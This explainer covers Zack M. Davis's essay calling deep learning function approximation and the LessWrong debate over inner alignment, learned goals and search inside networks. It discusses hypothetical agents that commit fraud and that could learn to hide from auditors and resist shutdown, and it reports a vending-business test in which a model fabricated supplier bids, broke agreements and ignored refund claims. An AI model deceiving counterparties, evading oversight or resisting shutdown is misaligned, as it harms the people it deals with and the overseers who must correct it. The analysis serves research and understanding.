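# Zack M. Davis's "'Deep Learning' Is Function Approximation" and the debate over learned goals

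## What does it mean to call deep learning function approximation?

*"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation* is an essay on how people should picture neural networks. Zack M. Davis, a web programmer, published it on 21 March 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many members expect advanced artificial intelligence to endanger humanity. Deep learning is the technique behind current chatbots, image generators and game-playing programs. Engineers write a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, called a neural network. A computer then changes the numbers, a little at a time, until the formula's outputs come close to the answers in a set of examples. Davis argues that this is curve fitting on a very large scale, and that many LessWrong readers imagine something else.

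According to Davis, people imagine these systems as something like an animal. Because engineers "train" them instead of programming them, people picture a wild creature that obeys while it depends on its keepers and turns on them once it can seize power and reward itself. In another version, engineers evolve a brain whose workings nobody chose. Davis called "training" "just a suggestive name". He granted that nobody understands mechanistically how networks perform their tasks, and that this opacity might be a grave risk, but he complained that people who misdescribe the technology will look for the danger in the wrong place.

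### The joke and the plain version

Davis replaces familiar terms with long technical ones, starting in the essay's first heading, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, and then remarks that "some authors" use the ordinary name "for some reason". Deep neural networks become multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators, and reinforcement learning (training in which actions that lead to higher reward become more likely) becomes "success-antecedent computation boosting". LessWrong members call this kind of exercise "tabooing" a word, which means avoiding the word and stating what they meant by it instead. The statistician Rob Tibshirani made a similar joke in the 1990s with a glossary on the theme that machine learning renames what statisticians already study. *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical)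 statistics*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, mentions the glossary but warns that a purely statistical view misses crucial aspects of deep learning's success.

The device divided readers. A self-described novice found the post charming and informative. Another reader got through the "rhetorical shenanigans" and still could not see why Davis had not simply said what he meant. One commenter made a more substantial complaint, that the new terms have associations of their own. "Function approximator" makes most people think of a polynomial drawn through points, which is a poor guide to a modern network, and the commenter thought a nonsense word like "blipblop" would have been less misleading. Davis told a different critic that he was writing for people like himself eight months earlier, who had read a lot about the future of AI but no AI textbooks.

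He later tried again in a self-review beneath the post. He wrote it between May 2024 and March 2026, most probably for LessWrong's annual Review of posts from 2024, a round of retrospective comments and votes. *Are we full of bullshit?* announced that round to members. LessWrong published the results on 7 February 2026 in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, where RobertM (2026) saluted Davis as the round's most disagreed-with reviewer.

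Davis dropped the joke in his self-review. He wrote that many people who read LessWrong but not textbooks come away thinking of deep learning as evolving an animal to do their bidding, which is frightening because nobody controls evolution. He did not get that impression from Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), which he described as a book of computational statistics about fitting models to data. He said he was not arguing that mathematics cannot hurt anyone, and agreed that it can kill. He wanted readers to think about how a model's outputs interpolate the training data, meaning how they fill in the gaps between known examples. He ended by telling them to skip his post and read Prince's book, or Christopher and Hugh Bishop's *Deep Learning* (2024).

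The textbooks are good evidence about how networks are trained but weaker evidence about what training produces, since a book can explain exactly how to fit a network without explaining what the fitted network does internally to reach its answers. One commenter made this point by parody, hoping that new editions would cover it. The textbook view is also common. *Wait, you mean many people don't already see things this way?*, a comment on another LessWrong thread, described "black-box function approximation" as roughly the working assumption of the average machine-learning practitioner, and said it undersold the technology.

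### The formula

A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. For a program that recognizes handwritten digits, the input x is an array of pixel values and the output y is the digit they depict. Nobody can write this rule down directly. A function approximator is a formula f(x, θ) that can approximate it, where θ (theta) is a list of adjustable numbers called parameters. Depending on θ, the same formula can return nonsense or identify digits. A language model is also a function approximator. Its input is a stretch of text, and its output is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

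In a neural network, the formula has layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, then adds up the results and a constant (an affine transformation). The unit then applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum. One popular rule, ReLU (rectified linear unit), changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Without a nonlinear rule, extra layers would add nothing because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, as Antikythera's *Learning*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, points out.

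A network with two such units is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

Below x = 0 both units give zero, so f is flat. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, and f rises with slope 1. Above 1 both are active, and f equals x − 2(x − 1), or 2 − x, which has slope −1. The graph is a tent of straight segments, with a bend wherever a unit switches on. Larger networks of this type are also "piecewise linear", which means that for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network reduces to one affine formula, and the formula changes only where the pattern changes. With many inputs the segments become flat facets in a high-dimensional space, and a large network can have an enormous number of them.

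Davis wrote that such formulas "can approximate any function", but the theorem behind the phrase is narrower. For any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with enough units stays within that margin across the range. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right parameters, and it does not cover inputs outside the range. The second limitation matters in practice. *How we solve problems we don't fully understand*, a set of teaching notes on regression, gives the example of a polynomial that closely tracks part of a circular orbit but goes wrong very quickly beyond the stretch used to fit it. A ReLU network fitted to a wave between −10 and 10 also goes wrong, because beyond its last bend it continues forever in a straight line.

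One commenter pointed out that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are not piecewise linear. Their attention layers use the input to compute a weight for each part of the text, then multiply those weights by other quantities that also depend on the input. Such products generally vary along smooth curves, not straight segments. Davis's remark that piecewise-linear functions remain piecewise linear however many pieces they have therefore does not apply to chatbots. His main description still holds, because a transformer is a formula f(x, θ) whose parameters come from fitting.

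### Fitting it to data

Training needs a measure of how far the formula's outputs are from the desired ones, called a loss function. For numerical outputs a common choice is the squared error, (f(x, θ) − y)². For outputs that are probabilities it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that gave the right digit a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and at 0.9 the loss drops to 0.11. (Whether anything resembling the loss function ends up inside the network is a separate dispute.)

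Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps. Take the simplest possible formula, f(x) = wx, with one parameter w that starts at 0, and a single example in which the input 1 should give the output 2. The loss is (w − 2)², and its derivative, the rate at which it changes as w increases, is 2(w − 2). At w = 0 the derivative is −4, so the loss falls as w grows. The computer moves w against the derivative by a fraction of its size. With a step size of 0.1:

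- first step: w = 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56;
- second step: the derivative is now 2(0.4 − 2) = −3.2, so w = 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, and the loss drops to about 1.64.

Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and after twenty steps w is about 1.98. Training a large network repeats this process, but each step adjusts billions of parameters at once, usually based on a small random batch of examples.

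The fitted formula also gives outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Given the input 3, it returns about 6. The single training example is equally compatible with f(x) = 2x², which would return 18, or with a constant 2. The data cannot decide between these, so the output for 3 depends on which formula was chosen. Generalization, the behaviour of a trained model on inputs outside its training data, always depends in this way on something besides the data.

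### Why very large networks were a surprise

A formula with more parameters than examples can usually reproduce every example exactly in infinitely many ways, most of them useless for new inputs. Statisticians call it overfitting when the curve passes through every point, measurement errors included, and swings wildly between points. Networks with far more parameters than data often do well on new inputs, even though this reasoning implies they should fail. Davis called this the big empirical surprise of the 2010s.

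This pattern is called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new inputs first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. At the peak, there is essentially one way to fit all the points, and it is usually contorted. A model with more parameters can fit the same points in more ways, some of them much smoother, and training tends to end up at one of the better ones. One commenter's intuition was that a very large model can store each example's noise in a narrow spike at that example and leave the general trend intact.

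Another commenter rejected the explanation, writing that deep learning works because of built-in regularization such as dropout, "and not because 'the trend reverses'", and that a polynomial with seven billion parameters would give poor results. Regularization is any technique that discourages complicated fits, and dropout does so by switching off random units during training. The claim is wrong as stated. Researchers have produced double descent in ordinary linear regression, with no dropout and no penalty on complexity, and image classifiers trained without either still generalize reasonably well. Adding explicit regularization tends to flatten the peak, so it can hardly be the cause of the second descent.

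A small extension of the earlier example shows how the fitting procedure alone can favour a simpler solution. Let the formula be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 0, and let the only example have x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 2. Any value of w₂ fits perfectly as long as w₁ is 2. But because x₂ is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves w₂ at 0 and adds no dependence on x₂ that the data do not support. The commenter was partly right, since size alone doesn't guarantee a good result and a huge polynomial fitted carelessly would be bad. The outcome depends on which formula engineers choose and how they fit it.

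How far this goes in real networks is less settled. In the lecture slides *Deep Learning in Economics*, Fernández-Villaverde (2025) makes the strong claim that deep networks can be shown to find the most regular function that passes through the data. Davis said more loosely that larger models admit "algorithmically simpler functions" that fit. The evidence for such a simplicity bias needs its own discussion. Double descent also describes image classifiers better than it describes current language models, which usually have far fewer parameters than training tokens.

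Davis wrote that an acquaintance asked him why this "niceness" should persist as systems become more capable. Davis answered that a bigger function approximator is still a function approximator. That is true, but it doesn't answer the acquaintance's question of whether good behaviour would continue on new inputs, because a large network can also represent badly behaved functions.

### From a table to a network: the Atari example

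Davis used a decade-old result to show how a frightening headline looks after some reading. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues trained networks to play seven Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The networks beat a human expert on three of them. Mnih and colleagues started from Q-learning, a method about two decades older. It keeps a table with a row for each state of the game and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future score from taking action a in state s, with later points counting somewhat less than immediate ones. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes takes a random one to test actions that currently have low entries.

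After each move the program corrects one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the score just gained, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount γ sets how much later points count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the entry for "move up" is 0, the move earns 1 point, the best entry in the next state is 2, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the entry moves halfway to it, to 1.4. If the program keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table provably converges on the correct values.

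The table is impractical for Atari games because there are too many possible screens. Mnih and colleagues used four successive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input, which allows about 10 to the power 68,000 combinations. Hardly any of these occur in play, but those that do are still far too many to tabulate, and a program that had to revisit an exact screen before it could use its experience would learn almost nothing. Davis instead attributed the problem to continuous states, using a version of Pong in which six decimal numbers give the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The screens that Mnih and colleagues used are discrete, since each pixel takes one of a limited set of values.

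So Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a network that takes the screens as input and returns an estimated value for each possible action. Similar screens produce similar estimates, which lets the program apply experience with one position to positions it has never seen. Davis argued that "we swapped out a table" for a function approximator is an importantly different story from "deep learning is like evolving brains". The first accurately describes what the engineers changed.

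Calling this function approximation makes the fitting sound more ordinary than it was. A handwriting program is trained on a fixed set of digits that people have labelled, but the Atari network had no labelled answers. Its training target was the score just gained plus its own estimate of what would follow, so an error in one estimate could spread to others. Each adjustment also changed the estimated values of many screens at once, a case that the convergence proof for tables does not cover. The training data changed too, because the program encountered different screens as its play changed. Mnih and colleagues made training more stable by using random samples of stored past play.

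One commenter thought that equating neural networks with function approximators mostly stops being useful once training becomes this involved. The commenter also listed eight things people might mean by "the system", from the code that computes a single output to the finished product used by hostile users, and suspected that some of the disagreement came from people discussing different ones. In the Atari case, the network is a function from screens to estimated scores. The engineers wrote separate code by hand to pick the highest estimate, make an occasional random move and feed the next screen back in.

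## Does training put a loss function, or a goal, inside the network?

The claim Davis attacked most directly comes from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 16, he wrote that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not create "an explicit internal representation of the loss function" that the AI then pursues in situations unlike its training. His evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people do not set out to spread their genes, and many use contraception.

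Davis quoted this item but cut the sentence in which Yudkowsky gave his reasons. Yudkowsky called evolution the only known case of the phenomenon and said he saw deep theoretical reasons to expect it again. He argued that a search process with limited resources will first find solutions that score well without having the score as their goal. He thought this ruled out any plan that trains an AI with a simple, well-chosen loss function and assumes the AI will pursue the same thing.

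Yudkowsky's terms "inner" and "outer" come from Evan Hubinger and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), whose title Davis parodied in his heading "Risks From Learned Approximation". The paper considers a training process that searches through possible systems and finds one that itself runs a search, for example through possible moves in a game. Training selects systems by a base objective, and the system it selects chooses outputs by a mesa-objective. Inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective, and outer alignment means the base objective matches what the designers want.

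Suppose engineers train a robot to collect litter and reward it whenever a camera shows a clean floor. If the robot learns to push litter under the rug, the engineers rewarded the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment fails if they reward the right thing but the robot learns to collect red objects, including toys, because all the litter in training happened to be red. One commenter under Davis's post used "inner alignment" more loosely to mean getting a model to generalize to situations outside its training data. That problem exists whether or not the network contains anything like an agent.

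### One number fitted to three

Davis agreed that fitting a function does not put a representation of the loss function inside the fitted function. He asked why anyone would want that, and what it would even mean. In his example, a statistician fits a straight line to points by minimizing squared error, but the line contains no general procedure for minimizing squared error.

An even smaller example is fitting a single constant c to the numbers 1, 2 and 9. With squared error, the loss is (c − 1)² + (c − 2)² + (c − 9)², which is lowest at the mean, c = 4, where it equals 38. With absolute error, the loss is |c − 1| + |c − 2| + |c − 9|, which is lowest at the middle value, c = 2, where it equals 8. The choice of loss function can change the answer a good deal. If the 9 were 90, squared error would give 31 and absolute error would still give 2. But neither answer contains the loss function that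 selected it. Someone given only the number 4 could not tell whether it came from squared error on 1, 2 and 9 or from absolute error on 1, 4 and 9.

Davis concluded that a loss function implies nothing without its data. He suspected that people who talk otherwise assume that training produces an inner agent and that an agent must have a utility function (a ranking of outcomes by preference), so they picture training as a botched attempt to give the agent the loss function as its utility function. He quoted the engineer Jack Gallagher, who compared the debate to discussing crash tests with people who insist that a car's wheels must be made of little cars.

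Yudkowsky didn't want a loss function inside the network either, so Davis's question about why anyone would want one there is a weaker objection to him than it may seem. In item 18 of his list, Yudkowsky warns that an AI that perfectly pursued its reward signal would still be lethal, since it could obtain high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who supply it. He aimed item 16 at other people's proposals. The example of the line is also limited, because a line has only two parameters and no room for a procedure. It proves that fitting need not put an optimizer inside the fitted object, but a network with billions of parameters could still contain one.

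### Replies about what "loss function" means

One commenter thought Davis and Yudkowsky meant different things by "loss function". On this reading, Davis means the general rule, such as squared error, while Yudkowsky means the rule with the training data already filled in. For example, when fitting a constant c, squared error alone doesn't favor any value, but squared error on 1, 2 and 9 is 3(c − 4)² + 38, which ranks every possible c and puts 4 first. A goal could at least be a ranking of possible answers. This reading also answers Davis's question, because if the data include many outcomes that people rated good or bad, engineers may well want a model that represents the difference between good and bad outcomes. It makes Yudkowsky's sentence meaningful, but gives no reason to think that training produces such a representation.

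A longer reply pointed out that a network with the lowest possible loss behaves exactly as if it were trying to minimize that loss, whatever happens inside it. Decision theorists often define utility functions by behaviour in this way, and by that standard even a regression line has the goal of minimizing squared error on its data. The commenter concluded that Davis would then be wrong to call the idea of such a goal meaningless, and Yudkowsky would be wrong to deny that the network has it. But Yudkowsky wrote about an explicit internal representation, which is a claim about the network's mechanism, not its behaviour.

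The behavioural argument also applies only to the training data. The rules 2x, 2x² and "always 2" from the earlier example all have zero loss on its one data point and so behave as perfect minimizers, but they give different outputs for the input 3. Real networks don't reach the minimum anyway. The commenter added that a system that really cared only about loss on its training data would probably do nothing catastrophic, since it wouldn't be planning for any world beyond those data. It also might not do anything useful on new problems, which are largely what engineers train networks for.

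### Replies about what a function can contain

The commenter who parodied the textbooks complained that the phrase "function approximator" obscures how the function is computed. Two programs can give the same answers to multiplication problems, one by looking them up in a table and the other by carrying digits. A table for long numbers would take too much memory, so a program with limited memory has to calculate the answers. The commenter proposed "approximative function calculators" as a better name and guessed that networks that play chess well must in some sense look ahead, because looking ahead is so useful in chess. On this view, a training process that searches for accurate functions could find one that itself performs a search.

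The writer Gwern objected to the line example itself. Points on a line can stand for anything, including algorithms, so with a suitable encoding a point or a line can represent squared-error minimization. Gwern thought that large language models already do something of this kind, since they can infer a pattern from a few examples in a prompt and can write working code for new optimization methods or reward functions. (Gwern's complaint that Davis was saying networks are "just" functions is a separate argument.)

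Gwern's argument from encodings is correct as a point about possibility. Any program can be stored as a number, even the number 4, provided that something else decodes the number and runs the program. But the argument does not settle whether the rest of the network does the decoding, which is the useful question. There is some evidence that this can happen. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a long line of research in which networks learned to carry out regression on examples supplied in their input. Such a network contains a procedure for fitting lines, but it applies the procedure to the problem it is given, which is different from pursuing the loss that its own training minimized. Similarly, a network can write code for a reward function without being steered by that function.

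One commenter defended Yudkowsky on other grounds, arguing that he did not need a theory of what happens inside neural networks because he had reasoned backwards from what a superintelligence would have to do. It would have to actively steer towards outcomes, the commenter said, and Yudkowsky wanted alignment methods that would work on such a system. This is a reasonable defence of the item as a warning, but it assumes a powerful optimizer, while Davis was asking whether fitting functions to data is likely to produce one.

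### Turner's version of the objection

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a related argument in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). One commenter called the point he shares with Davis the "type error" objection, after the programming term for using one kind of thing where another belongs. The objection is that a loss function or reward is a tool for adjusting a system, and people mistake it for a candidate goal of that system.

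Turner argued that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's habits of spotting and grabbing trash. They don't automatically make the button press itself the robot's aim. By the same reasoning, an agent that never took a certain drug in training will not want it later merely because taking it would produce high reward.

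Davis doubted that we should expect a trained network to contain goals. Turner was willing to suppose that it does, but denied that reward would be the main one. His robot might come to care about binning trash, which would be a full learned goal. Turner also rejected Yudkowsky's remark that evolution is the only known case. He argued that every human is a case too, because the brain's reward system produces values that differ from reward, and that learning within one brain resembles network training more closely than evolution does.

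Gwern disagreed with Turner too. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to LessWrong, reports Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The answer seems to depend on the algorithm. If programmers write a search for the moves with the highest predicted score, they have designed the program to seek a high score. Turner confined his original argument to methods with no such search. In 2025 he also conceded he had overlooked that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

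*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* applies the type objection to inner alignment. The base objective scores whole systems, while the mesa-objective scores the options that one system considers. Because these scores apply to different things, they cannot "agree", and the post concludes that a perfect match may be impossible even in principle.

That conclusion is too strong for ordinary training, as a reply to the post explained. The score of a system m is usually just an average of scores for its individual outputs:

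F(m) = average over inputs x of u(x, m(x))

Here u(x, m(x)) is the score for giving the output m(x) in response to x. For an image of a handwritten 7, u is highest for the output "7". If the system picks its outputs by an internal ranking, that ranking and u now apply to the same outputs, so anyone who knew both could compare them. Another reply offered a fully trained Q-learning table for a three-state game as a counterexample, since it is hard to see what more learning the objective could involve. But that program has visited every state, so it will never face a new one. Neither reply settles whether a match on the training inputs would extend to other inputs.

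### Search inside game-playing networks

Evidence for the guess about chess came within three months. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network. They removed the engine's hand-written search through moves and replies and examined the network alone, which takes one board position and returns a probability for each legal move in a single pass. The network was a plain function approximator, which its developers had fitted to the results of searches run by an earlier version of the engine.

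From 900,000 chess puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. They looked for traces of the player's next move but one, meaning the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. They found three kinds of evidence:

- They replaced the network's internal values for one square at a time with values from a slightly altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this to the square where the later move would land cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square averaged 0.55.
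- A single number in the network's twelfth layer controls how much information passes from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Setting it to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same component to zero had a much smaller effect.
- A probe, which is a small model trained to read information out of a network's internal values, identified where the later move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe managed 15% on a network with random parameters.

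The puzzles were ones where looking ahead should help most, so these figures do not describe ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which is what most people would mean by search. Cruz (2025) studied that question in the same engine's network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, and found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied a lot between positions.

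The case for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined a network trained by reinforcement learning, with no built-in model of the game and no hand-written planner. Using probes, they could read off whether the network was going to push a box from each square, and in which direction. Together these readings formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes changed a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before acting, its routes became more accurate.

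They then tested whether the routes control behaviour. For each of two experiments, they designed 200 levels with a short solution and a long one, and altered the network's internal values to encode the long route. The network followed the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when it was a path for the player, depending on which layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% when it was a route for a box. Alterations of similar size in random directions worked in only 4% to 34% of cases.

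Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the method to the parameters of a similar network. Certain parameters extend a route by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same parameters carry back along the route, erasing its last steps so that another route can take over. Wiping the stored values that hold these routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the network's other stored values cut it by 10.5%. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the route-extending parameters by a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had been trained only on 10-by-10 boards. It is hard to describe this network accurately without mentioning a planning procedure, which it learned in training rather than from a programmer.

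Both Sokoban networks have a design that suits the task, with internal values laid out like the board and repeated computation before each move. There is less evidence of planning in language models. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans several words ahead when it writes a couplet. According to their report, it picks possible rhyme words before it starts the second line, and changing the chosen word inside the model changes the line it writes.

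### A plan for one puzzle and a goal that lasts

These results are evidence that a fitted function can contain a search. Davis had not denied this, and had written that he could not rule out inner agents. But "might be possible" now understates what researchers have found in games.

A search still needs a target, but that target may last only as long as the task. The chess network processes each position separately and carries nothing over to the next. Looking two moves ahead for a checkmate does not give it a goal of winning tomorrow's game, continuing to run or avoiding retraining. None of these experiments tested for such lasting goals, and chess and Sokoban give a network little opportunity to show them.

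The chess network also shows that a learned search need not determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the network would output if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but later layers replaced the winning move, which was usually part of a sacrifice, with a quieter one. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal values to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

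They also checked what the training target would have been in these positions. On average, it would have put 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. The network had learned a preference for safe play that presumably helped in most training games, and it applied that preference even in rare positions where the training target favored a different move. This is close to what Yudkowsky's item 16 describes, on a very small scale. But the preference looks more like a habit than an aim, and it overrode the part of the network that was looking ahead.

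The Sokoban network comes closer to having a learned goal. Bush and colleagues found that it still formed sensible plans on levels unlike those it trained on, with extra boxes and targets or with walls that appeared partway through. It seems to steer towards getting boxes onto targets in new situations. We can't tell from these levels whether that goal is the same as its reward, because in all of them the network earns reward by putting boxes on targets. An experimenter would need levels where earning reward and putting boxes on targets require different actions.

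## Which dangers remain if no inner agent is assumed?

Davis distinguished two threat models, or specific accounts of how a technology could cause harm, that he thought other LessWrong members were treating as one. In the first, engineers fit a network to data and an agent with its own goals forms inside it, unnoticed. In the second, people set out to build an agent and use networks as components. Davis thought the first was possible but called it "not my default guess". He expected somebody to build the agent on purpose.

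So he still allowed for dangerous agents in the future. The two accounts differ over where the agent's goal comes from, and therefore where an inspector should look for it. People who build an agent on purpose choose what it pursues, such as a score, and anyone with access can read that choice, even if nobody foresees its consequences. A goal that emerged in training would exist only as a pattern in the parameters, so an inspector could read all the code and the whole scoring rule without finding it.

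### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

Davis's example of a deliberately built system is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, together with its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). These programs approximate two functions. One takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. The other takes a position and returns an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Programmers wrote a search, called Monte Carlo tree search, that uses both functions to explore possible future moves.

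Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the procedure for AlphaGo Zero, the version between the two. The program follows one line of play at a time from the current position. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average estimate from earlier lines through that move, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with P = 0.6 that has been tried nine times gets a bonus proportional to 0.06. A move with P = 0.4 that has been tried once gets 0.2, so the search tries the second move next unless its Q is clearly worse. When the program reaches a position new to the search, it runs the network on that position and updates Q and N for every move along the line. After 1,600 lines, which take about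 0.4 seconds, it plays a move, favouring those it tried most often.

Training then uses the search's results as the desired outputs. The program plays against itself and stores, for each position, the share of visits each move received (π) and the final result of the game (z). Gradient descent lowers

(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large parameters, where v is the network's estimate of the result and p its move probabilities. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but the search spent 400 of its 1,600 lines on A and 1,200 on B. The targets are 0.25 and 0.75, so training shifts the network towards B. If v was 0.2 and the program went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training raises v for positions like this one. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn supplies better targets.

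Davis's summary attributes this loop to AlphaGo, but training on the search's own results came with AlphaGo Zero. The error does not affect Davis's argument. AlphaGo's engineers trained one network on the moves of human experts and improved it by reinforcement learning, then trained a second network to predict who would win when the first played itself. AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) kept its design for AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

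Much of the playing strength comes from combining the network with search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the full AlphaGo Zero program an Elo rating of 5,185, but rated its network at 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. Search alone doesn't explain the results either, since AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

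Some of the looking ahead in this design still happens inside the network. Leela Chess Zero's network, which had the same kind of training, learned to look ahead. Building an agent on purpose could therefore also produce some of the hidden machinery that worries Yudkowsky.

### A system that maximizes a bank balance

Davis then imagined a system of this type acting in the real world, with the money in a particular bank account replacing the game result. Suppose its search tries sending a customer the same invoice twice, the customer pays both, and the balance rises by $200 instead of $100. Training raises the network's estimate for double invoices. Because the network generalizes, its estimates also rise for similar actions, such as billing for goods that never shipped, and the search examines those sooner. With each round, the estimates become more accurate and the system commits fraud more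 often.

Every component here works as designed, and the network's predictions for new actions are correct. Davis wrote that "you're approximating the wrong function and get what you measure". He cited a saying among engineers that anyone surprised by a network's behaviour has not looked closely enough at its training data. This is a failure of outer alignment. Yudkowsky warns of the same kind of failure in item 18 of his list, so the two agree about this danger more than the essay's tone suggests.

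The example can also be extended beyond what Davis discusses. A search that looked far enough ahead would find that the balance grows more if auditors notice nothing and nobody switches the program off. A score, a strong search and accurate predictions about people would therefore be enough to produce concealment and resistance to shutdown, which people usually associate with a scheming inner agent.

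Davis thought that people who can recognize fraud could easily leave it out of the training examples, though the system in his example looks only at the balance. Leaving it out would help less than he implied. The network would have no data showing that fraud is bad, and it might extend its high estimates from honest invoices to dishonest ones. Engineers would need to catch fraud and score it as a loss.

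In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation that closely resembles Davis's example, an AI model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers, prices and refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists a single headline score, the money the model has at the end. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in a competitive version of the test. While competing, it fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

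However, the model got its goal differently than in Davis's story. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that in an earlier run, the testers instructed each model to maximize its final balance. Nobody had trained the network to maximize that balance. The test shows how a deliberately built agent behaves when people give it a crude measure of success, but it cannot show that training on the measure caused the fraud.

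### Careful designs may lose

The essay suggests that engineers can use function approximators more safely by fitting them to processes that people already trust, and by not searching harder than the system's "representation of value can support". A flawed score can be fairly safe under a weak search but disastrous under a strong one. Suppose one plan in a million is a fraud that the score rewards. A search through 100 random plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. A search through ten million will find about ten, and will choose one of them if fraud scores highest.

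Davis's only comment on regulation was that the threat model matters to anyone who wants to prohibit bad agents. The two accounts suggest different rules, though he proposed none. A regulator who feared emergent agents would have reason to restrict the training of large networks for any purpose, or to make developers examine what forms inside them. A regulator more worried about deliberate agents could limit what developers reward and what a system may do without human approval, such as moving money.

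Davis conceded that all this might be "cold comfort" to people who expect a competitive future. Designs that respect human values more carefully may fail to keep up with more powerful systems that search harder. In that case, he wrote, it may not matter in the long run that people can build helpful and harmless language agents today. So even if everyone understood neural networks correctly, a company could still build the bank-account system because it earns more.

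Some leading researchers want to build systems more like AlphaZero. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict agents that become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", with less reliance on human data. Silver is the lead author of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on LessWrong, agrees that powerful future AI may have more in common with MuZero, a later program in the AlphaZero line, than with language models. But it "strenuously" rejects the idea that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare. This dispute is about the deliberate threat model, and neither side's argument assumes a hidden agent.

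### Is "function approximator" an argument?

Gwern accused Davis of the "just" fallacy, in which someone says that a language model is "just" next-token prediction and expects listeners to conclude that it can't do much, when they should conclude that next-token prediction can do a great deal. Gwern parodied this reasoning by arguing that an artificial general intelligence is only an index into the digits of pi, and an index is an ordinary number, so the intelligence is harmless.

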